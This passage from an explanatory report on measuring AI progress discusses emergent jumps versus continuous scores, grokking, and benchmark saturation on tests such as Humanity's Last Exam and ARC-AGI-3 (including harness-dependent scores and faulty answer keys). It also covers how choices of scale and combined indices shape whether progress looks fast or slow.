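The sorting may have created part of the pattern, since the same small models determine which questions count as easy and then supply the points on the graph. If medium-sized models favour option C, questions whose answer is C will look easy and the rest will look hard. Scores on the two groups will then diverge at those sizes and converge once the preference fades, even if no model has learned anything about the subject. Wu and Lo didn't find the pattern on three tests where scores rise steadily with scale, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, a preference for one letter matters less when models already know many of the answers. Researchers could test the explanation by shuffling the answer options. Wu and Lo's appendix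 describes the pattern the other way round for two of the six tests, which may be a mistake.

Their results also depend on which continuous score they use. With p as defined above, performance still rose sharply on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, but rose smoothly on a test of Persian questions. When they used the plain probability of the right option, without dividing by the total for all the options, the jump remained on MMLU but disappeared on the arithmetic test.

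Wu and Lo also tried to predict the jumps. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the take-off point, then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped curve missed. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts. The method has not yet predicted a jump in advance, because Wu and Lo knew where the take-off was when they chose which models to include, and they chose the type of curve after seeing the trends.

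### Steps inside a smooth loss

A smoothly falling loss may be the sum of many sudden steps. If a network learned a hundred equally important skills at evenly spaced times, each in an instant, its total loss would fall in almost a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps in two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One had 9 million parameters and learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers recorded its loss on each of 5,000 output tokens every 20 training steps and grouped tokens whose loss fell in similar ways. The groups largely matched the positions of the digits, but they didn't pick out sums that involve carrying a one, which never made up more than 51 percent of a group.

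They then divided up the loss on each token. A training step moves all the network's parameters slightly, and this movement has a component in each of many directions. For a single token,

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it)

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up one direction's contributions over the whole of training shows how much of the improvement came from it. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most steeply and grouped the tokens again, one direction at a time. This time carries made up 97 percent of the purest group. In 36 percent of the groups, the sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the total loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on the ordinary loss had such a late bend.

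The other network had 40 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Using up to fifty directions produces many more groups than using a single loss curve, and the best of many groups will tend to be purer by chance. The test for a breakthrough also picks the point where a curve bends most, even if the bend isn't sharp. Usually, the loss on the tokens in a group stayed smooth, and only the contribution from one direction showed steps. A user who gave the network sums throughout training might never have noticed it suddenly learning to carry. A fine enough breakdown can find sudden steps in progress that is steady for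 every practical purpose, just as a harsh score can make steady progress look sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that applying their method to large models takes a lot of compute.

### Grokking and hidden progress

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with no change in the training method, it starts answering new ones correctly too. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small networks trained on simple mathematical operations.

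*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the common example of modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a network on some of the 144 possible sums and test it on the rest. The network can memorise the training sums, which doesn't help with the others, or it can learn a rule that works for all of them.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that a network of this kind had learned. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. Knowing this let them measure how much of the rule was already present at earlier checkpoints. One measure tested how well the network did with only the parts of the calculation that the rule uses. Another removed those parts to test how much the network relied on them for its training examples. Both measures changed while the network still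 did poorly on new sums. Its performance on those sums jumped later, when it lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rule.

On these measures, the jump looks gradual. But the researchers needed the finished network to find out what to measure, so no one could have used them to predict the first such jump. The measures could help predict a later one only if another network learned a similar rule.

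Du and colleagues suggest that something related to grokking may explain their thresholds, because a language model could learn one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting most of its training text poorly. The comparison is loose because grokking networks are trained on the same few examples thousands of times, while 93 percent of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once.

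### Why a smooth loss does not predict a test score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced why scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than the loss. The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability of that answer among everything the model could write. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 2 percent and the wrong one 1 percent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4 percent and 5 percent. The probability of the right answer has doubled, so the loss on it has fallen, but its share of the two options' combined probability has dropped from 67 to 44 percent, so the larger model gets the question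 wrong.

They examined five model families on twelve benchmarks, one question at a time. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they instead used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the answer options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. The percentage was about as low for the Brier score and lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

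Schaeffer was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that used the Brier score to remove jumps. The two results are compatible, because a score may rise smoothly on average even though its changes on individual questions are hard to predict. To forecast accuracy on a question, people would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

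Du and colleagues found a much closer link between loss and scores, with rank correlations stronger than −0.94 on ten of their twelve tests. They averaged over whole tests and compared models trained on the same text, so much of the noise on individual questions cancelled out. On MMLU the correlation was only −0.80, and even that figure includes checkpoints from after the threshold, which someone making a forecast before it would not have had.

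### Training time, model size and calendar date

Grokking and the breakthroughs described by Kangaslahti and colleagues happen while a single network trains. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones. Du and colleagues plotted their results against loss, which combines the two because loss falls both during training and as models grow. When they plotted the results against compute instead, models of different sizes no longer followed the same curve on most tests. An ability that always appears at the same loss can therefore appear at different amounts of compute.

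None of these graphs has dates on the horizontal axis, although people who ask whether AI progress is gradual usually mean gradual over time. If a network groks halfway through training, outsiders see only the finished model. An ability that develops over a tenfold increase in compute takes a year to develop if developers increase compute tenfold annually, but more than three years if they double it annually. A developer who skips from one model size to one ten times larger will produce a jump in the public record, however smooth the curve between them is. A new training method can also cause a jump between two releases of the same size.

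Grokking is a sudden change that small networks undergo during training, so it is not evidence of a sudden improvement between this year's models and next year's. Smooth progress across yearly releases is likewise no evidence against sudden changes during training.

### Checking a claimed jump

Anyone who claims that an ability appeared suddenly should first plot a continuous score and mark the score expected from guessing. MMLU passes this check better than most tests, since its jump remained under the continuous scores used by both Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo. The BIG-Bench arithmetic jump remained under one continuous score but not under another, so anyone who calls it a sudden gain in ability has to explain why the score that shows the jump is the better measure.

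Researchers should also plot scores for separate groups of questions. If scores rose in some groups and fell in others while the average stayed flat, the models were already changing before the jump. Researchers should group the questions by subject, or by how hard people find them, so that the grouping doesn't depend on the results of the models being plotted.

Changing the prompt can move or remove a jump. Du and colleagues recall that people thought language models couldn't solve problems like those in GSM8K until researchers began prompting them to write out their reasoning. A jump between two models may only mark the size at which a particular prompt starts to work. MMLU answers are usually given as letters, so a small model that could produce the right answer may still fail to match it to the right letter. Scoring the text of each option would help to distinguish this failure from an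 inability to answer the question.

Training also involves chance, because networks start from random values and see their examples in random order. Suppose that at five increasing sizes, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of training runs acquire an ability. The share rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a clean switch, with every model up to some size failing and every larger one succeeding. Researchers can address this by repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that set these chance elements, but repeats are expensive for large models. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run took 20 days on 2,048 processors, so most researchers could afford repeats only at small sizes.

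The last check is whether something inside the network changed along with the score. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, because the network may not use it. Researchers who think they have found the mechanism behind a jump should disable it in the later model and see whether the score falls back to its earlier level.

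## Benchmark saturation: how a test's range limits what it can show

Every test can tell systems apart only within a certain range of ability. Below that range, at the test's floor, all systems score about zero, or about what guessing would get. Above it, at the ceiling, they all get nearly everything right. Steady progress at either end looks like a standstill, even when scores are continuous.

In the imaginary example above, the AI's effective IQ triples every year, and an IQ of 100 earns half marks on the exam. Suppose researchers had previously set an easier exam with the same formula, except that an IQ of 10 earns half marks.

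| Year | Effective IQ | Older exam (half marks at 10) | Newer exam (half marks at 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8.1 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 86% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 98% | 34.7% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 99.8% | 82.7% |

The same system's yearly gains over the same period are 46, 13 and 2 points on the older exam, so progress seems to stall, but 5, 29 and 48 points on the newer one, so progress seems to take off.

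The effect is large because these exams are sensitive to improvement mainly in the middle of their range. A 10 percent rise in IQ adds about 5 points to a score of 50 percent, but only 0.2 points to a score of 1 or 99 percent. The older exam would need about 290 questions for the expected difference between years 6 and 7 to exceed the usual margin of error, while the newer exam would need fewer than ten.

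Researchers usually stop using an exam once scores approach the maximum. If they switch to a harder exam in year 6, the best reported score falls from 86 percent in year 5 to 35 percent, even though the system has improved by the same factor as in every other year. Combined indices are meant to avoid this drop by statistically linking scores from different tests.

### Tests that models have to fail

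Designers often make new tests hard enough that current models score near the floor. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in January 2025, is a set of 2,500 mostly graduate-level questions from over a hundred subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted a harder test because leading models already scored over 90 percent on MMLU and similar benchmarks.

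Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes and collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its organizers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Human reviewers then refined these and chose the final set.

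GPT-4o then scored 2.7 percent on the exam and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 percent. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 13.4 percent, but that score covers only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design". The scores are above zero because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

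Filtering can also make later models look better than they are. Suppose a model always gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets another 300 right half the time and always gets the last 300 wrong. It scores 55 percent. If designers test it once on each question and drop the ones it gets right, about 450 questions remain. The model will get about 75 of those right on a second try, or 17 percent. A second model that also scored 55 percent on the full set, but with unrelated strengths, would still score about 55 percent on the filtered set. Anyone who saw only the filtered scores would think the second model was far better.

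Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the true gap would be smaller. But the bias favours models that the designers didn't use to filter questions, including every model released after the test.

### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from widely cited papers and from developers' own reports, where a benchmark had to appear at least five times to be included.

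For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. The usual formula divides s(1 − s), where s is a model's score, by the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 92 and 95 percent. Their formula gives a saturation index of 0.86, which counts as high, while the usual formula gives 0.05, which counts as low.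 When they tried the usual formula, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish scores clustered near the top of a test from scores clustered near the bottom. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that four leading models scored between 0 and 0.37 percent on a new set of 135 puzzle games. If each game counts as one question, those scores give an index of about 0.96, even though the models solved almost none of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call a cluster of low scores stagnation and reserve "saturation" for clusters near the ceiling. But they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index treats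 both cases alike.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many other features, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions reduce the standard error and therefore lower the saturation index.

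Tests that require written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. English-only tests were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Tests by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, including ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. That advantage may not last. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

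Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice may be sound, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the saturation rate from 50 to 25 percent, the number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall on average from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

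### Three score histories

The table gives early and recent best scores on three benchmarks. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines, among other things, what information the model can keep from one step to the next.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Task set or harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 (launch) | below 10% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 | Equal to earlier best scores |
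| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | 0.37%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 | Official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra | **Changed harness:** Provider Adapter |
| HLE | Early 2025 | 8.0%, o1 | Full set, with images |
| HLE | February 2026 | 48.4%, Gemini 3 Deep Think | Final set of 2,500 questions |
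| HLE | August 2026 | 55.5%, Claude Fable 5 | Run by Artificial Analysis |
| HLE-Diamond | October 2026 | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 | **Changed task set** |

HLE had already changed once, in April 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the organisers removed questions with errors and questions that a model could answer only by searching the web, then replaced some of them with questions from a reserve pool. Scores stayed about the same.

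Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. That was slightly early, as the best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, published the August figure on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. In October the company moved to HLE-Diamond, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 68 percent score on HLE-Diamond can't be compared with the earlier 55.5 percent, because both the model and the questions are different.

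ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports early scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent.

The scoring rule probably makes the rise look more sudden. At launch, as The Decoder explains, a system's score on each level was

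(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores 1 percent. If each new release halves the number of actions, the score goes from 1 to 4, 16 and 64 percent and then reaches the maximum. The real record has a similar shape, but it also depends on how many levels a model finishes at all, so the resemblance doesn't show that the number of actions was halving.

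A test's maximum score also hides further progress. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. A later system that needed half as many actions as Astra would barely improve on its score of 99.9 percent.

### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on 3 September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward notes they select. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long histories so the model can build on earlier work.

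The two headline figures also come from different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort, Astra scores between 36 and 60 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points under the Standard harness. It seems to make no difference under the Provider Adapter, but Astra is so close to the ceiling there that the test couldn't show an improvement. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation once, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

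Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3 percent, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with Sol's official 7.8 percent and Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But according to the developer guide Agentpedia, OpenAI used the public games, while the official scores come from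 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games without the two settings. Its 38.3 percent is about three times that score, which fits OpenAI's title, but almost five times the official 7.8 percent.

Whether such settings are fair depends on what the test is for. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that he accepts general-purpose settings any customer can use, provided that testers state them and their cost. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. Scores obtained with such harnesses mostly reflect how well the designers understand the game. In an experiment with Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

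Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's harness, but this result is harder to interpret. If it holds on games the company hadn't seen, much of the jump from 30.2 percent in July to 99.9 percent in September came from better memory in the software around the models. If the company had adapted its harness to the games, we can learn little about Opus 5 from the result.

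The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra. The Standard score is better for following the trend from one model to the next, because earlier models were tested under similar conditions.

### Faulty questions and false ceilings

Some tests have a ceiling well below 100 percent because their answer keys contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from HLE and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84 percent. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. One, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

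If the answer key were wrong for 16 percent of the questions on the older imaginary exam, the scores in years 4 to 7 would be about 33, 72, 82 and 84 percent. An observer might conclude that the system had reached a limit and still couldn't answer one question in six, although its true error rate had fallen to one in 500.

Filtering out questions that models can answer makes this problem worse. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models can correctly answer 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter rejects those and keeps the other 190 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 percent, and human reviewers have to find them.

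*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty HLE questions and retested models. All the models scored substantially higher on the revised questions and somewhat higher on the full exam. The models had also seemed badly overconfident on the original questions, partly because the answer key marked some of their confident, correct answers wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. Some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting itself, which can make an ambiguous question easier.

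SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, has a similar problem. Automated tests judge each fix, and Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit which found that many of these tests reject working solutions. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the benchmark's 500, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84 percent. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the audit can't show how common flaws are in the rest.

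### Rises without new ability

Scores can also rise without any gain in ability, if a model has seen the questions during training. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would get a share s of the other questions right. Its score is

m + (1 − m) × s

A model that can answer 40 percent of new questions and has memorised 30 percent of the test would score 58 percent. If a company's previous model had the same ability but had memorised nothing, its customers would see an 18-point gain.

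Faulty questions can help to show that a model has memorized a test's answers. If 16 percent of the answers in the key are known to be wrong, a score of 95 percent is suspicious, because a model that answered every question correctly would score 84 percent. A model might sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, but not on most of the faulty questions.

The OpenAI audit also found that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's software projects during training. HLE's organisers keep some questions private to check for this, and ARC Prize tests leading models on games it doesn't publish. It has to send those games to the model developers' servers, so it asks the developers not to keep the data. ARC Prize also releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year and compares scores on public and unpublished games.

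Differences between scores on public and unpublished tests can be hard to interpret. ARC Prize says that the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the unpublished ones, so a model that had seen neither should score lower on the public games. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the unpublished ones. Exposure to the public games could explain its higher score there, but OpenAI ran one of the tests and ARC Prize ran the other, and the 5.5-point gap is well within the 15-point difference that ARC Prize allows when it verifies outside submissions.

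A developer can also train a model on the type of puzzle a test uses without having the test's questions. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private puzzle test by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is only one small test, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, but the results suggest that some of the 30.2 percent came from training on similar games.

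Moving to private questions doesn't show how much contamination there was, either. When Artificial Analysis revised its overall index in October, it gave 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer releases, grew from 3 to 12 points. IT之家 concludes that the change removed scores inflated by training on public questions. But Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

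### Whether fast saturation shows fast progress

The saturation of one test after another is still some evidence that models are improving quickly. ARC Prize's games are mostly unfamiliar to the models, and within months Astra solved many that GPT-5.5 couldn't under similar conditions. Training on similar games might explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. By September, the results had shown that March's scores below 1 percent did not mean AI had stalled.

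How long a test takes to saturate depends on how difficult its designers make it. Suppose a system's IQ triples every year and is 24.3 in year 5, when researchers launch three exams. An exam counts as saturated once the system scores 95 percent. If an IQ of 10 earns half marks, the exam saturates in six months. If half marks require an IQ of 100, it takes 2.6 years, and if they require 1,000, it takes 4.7 years.

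The spread of difficulty among a test's questions also affects how quickly scores rise. On these exams, IQ has to grow 19-fold for a score to climb from 5 to 95 percent, which takes 2.7 years. If the questions were more alike in difficulty, so that the formula used the fourth power instead of the square, IQ would only have to grow 4.4-fold, which would take 1.3 years. Designers who pick questions slightly too hard for current models may therefore get a test on which scores start near zero and quickly approach the maximum, even if progress is no faster than before.

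How fast AI seemed to improve in 2026 depended on the test. Between February and August, the best HLE score rose by 7 points, from 48.4 to 55.5 percent. Between March and September, the best ARC-AGI-3 score under the official or Standard harness rose by 62 points. Many of the same companies had models tested on both. Progress looked slow on HLE, perhaps because wrong answer keys were holding scores down, and explosive on ARC-AGI-3.

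A series of tests would give better evidence of acceleration if each were equally hard for the models of its day and had a similar spread of difficulty. If models saturated each test sooner than the last, progress would probably be speeding up. The ARC-AGI series looks like a candidate, because scores on the second version took over a year to rise from single digits to 90 percent, while Astra reached 62.7 percent on the third within six months of its launch. But the third version replaced still puzzles with games and introduced the squared score, so part of the difference may come from the new design.

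## Units and combined indices: when the same progress looks faster or slower

A system that improves from 90 to 99 percent correct gains 9 percentage points, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9, but its error rate falls tenfold each time. People who agree on all three scores can still disagree about whether progress slowed, because they measure the steps in different units.

The right unit depends on how someone uses the system. Suppose an office runs 1,000 forms a day through it and pays a clerk to correct the mistakes. The first improvement saves 90 corrections a day and the second saves 9, so percentage points suit this office. Another office sends its forms out in batches of 100 and has to redo any batch that contains an error. Its share of clean batches rises from almost zero to 37 percent and then to 90 percent, so the second improvement is more valuable to this office.

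### Linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales

On a linear scale, equal differences count as equal steps. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios do. The logarithm of the error rate gives the "number of nines", so 90 percent has one nine, 99 percent has two and 99.9 percent has three. A log-odds scale uses the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Score | Number of nines | Log-odds |
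| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.00 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 6.9 |

Nines and log-odds nearly agree near 100 percent accuracy, because each tenfold fall in errors adds one nine and about 2.3 to the log-odds. They differ near zero, where a rise from 1 to 10 percent adds almost nothing in nines, since the error rate falls only from 99 to 90 percent, but adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 90 to 99 percent.

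All these scales put systems in the same order and differ only in the sizes of the steps between them. Some scales, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, show only order. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, with diamond at 10, corundum at 9 and topaz at 8, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than that between corundum and topaz. Any other increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well. On a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius, people can move the zero or change the size of the unit, but any other change would make the steps unequal.

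Saying that progress has accelerated means comparing the sizes of steps, which isn't possible on a scale that only ranks systems. Suppose a system's chance of outscoring a fixed rival on a maths test goes from 50 to 73 to 88 percent in two years. It gains 23 percentage points and then 15, so progress seems to be slowing down. In log-odds, the same results go from 0 to 1 to 2, which is steady progress, and in odds they go from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, which looks like acceleration.

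The forum post *General capability* uses these same winning chances to explain Elo ratings, which rank chess players on a log-odds scale. A given Elo difference always means the same chance of winning, so the unit has a real meaning, but the post points out that this meaning is limited to beating others.

### Rivals who converge on one metric and diverge on another

The choice of unit can also determine whether weaker developers seem to be catching up with stronger ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer, which spends more on training every year, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. With growth rates taken from earlier studies, effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and about 11-fold for the leader.

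If a metric P depends only on effective compute, and both developers start with the amount C₀, the gap between them after t years is

gap = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

where a is the slower yearly growth factor and b the faster one. Suppose P never falls as compute rises and has an upper bound, as a percentage score does. Both developers then approach the same limit, and the gap shrinks to zero. This happens on every bounded metric, whatever the two growth rates are. A graph of rivals converging on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 may therefore say more about the benchmark than about the rivals.

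On a metric without an upper bound, the rivals need not converge. They do so only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

(The theorem also requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.) Log log C grows extremely slowly. Squaring the compute always adds the same amount to it, whether C goes from 10^6 to 10^12 or from 10^12 to 10^24. With the growth rates above, the leader's log C ends up about 1.8 times the follower's, so the gap on a log log scale settles at ln 1.8, or about 0.6. On a metric that grows faster, such as log C, the gap widens forever.

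Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be as accurate as possible within each interval. The other wants the system to finish the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. As an invented numerical example, suppose two systems both start with an error rate of 10 percent per step, and errors are independent. The leader's error rate falls tenfold every two years, and the follower's falls tenfold every four.

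| Year | Leader's accuracy per step | Follower's accuracy per step | Gap in points | Steps the leader finishes half the time | Steps the follower finishes half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 99% | 96.8% | 2.2 | 69 | 22 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 | 693 | 69 |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 69,300 | 693 |

By year 8, an engineer who cares about task length would find the leading system a hundred times better, while one who cares about accuracy would hardly notice which system was running.

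Many familiar metrics come in such pairs, one bounded and the other not. Any cheap smartphone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion, so win rate against humans no longer separates cheap programs from the best ones, but a strength rating still can. The share of cases in which a model misbehaves is also bounded, but expected harm can grow even as that share falls if more capable models do more damage each time.

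A scale without an upper bound doesn't guarantee endless growth. Fogelson and colleagues note that in some board games, Elo ratings level off as programs get more computing time to choose their moves. Their theorems describe a limit that may be very far away. On a bounded metric, the gap first widens, as it does by year 2 in the table, and it may stay wide for a long time. The argument also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone, so a leader that keeps its methods secret could delay the convergence. Even a follower only 0.1 points behind gets nothing if the customer gives the whole contract to the best system.

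### How a combined index puts different tests on one scale

Percentages also can't be compared across tests, because a point on an easy test represents a different amount of ability than a point on a hard one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating test takers' ability and question difficulty together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

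expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a percentage. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 2, a model scores 88 percent when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12 percent when it is one unit below. The slope is larger when a benchmark's questions are more alike in difficulty.

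The two imaginary exams used above to illustrate saturation follow this formula exactly. Ability is the natural logarithm of the system's effective IQ, difficulty is ln 10 for the older exam and ln 100 for the newer one, and both slopes are 2. Suppose an analyst knows the slopes but has only these scores:

| System | Older exam | Newer exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 4 | 40% | not taken |
| Year 5 | 86% | 5.6% |
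| Year 7 | not taken | 82.7% |

Dividing the log-odds of a score by the slope gives the distance between the system's ability and the exam's difficulty. The year-4 system is 0.2 units below the older exam. The year-5 system is 0.9 above the older exam and 1.4 below the newer one, so the newer exam is 2.3 units harder. The year-7 system is 0.8 above the newer exam, which puts it 3.1 above the older one.

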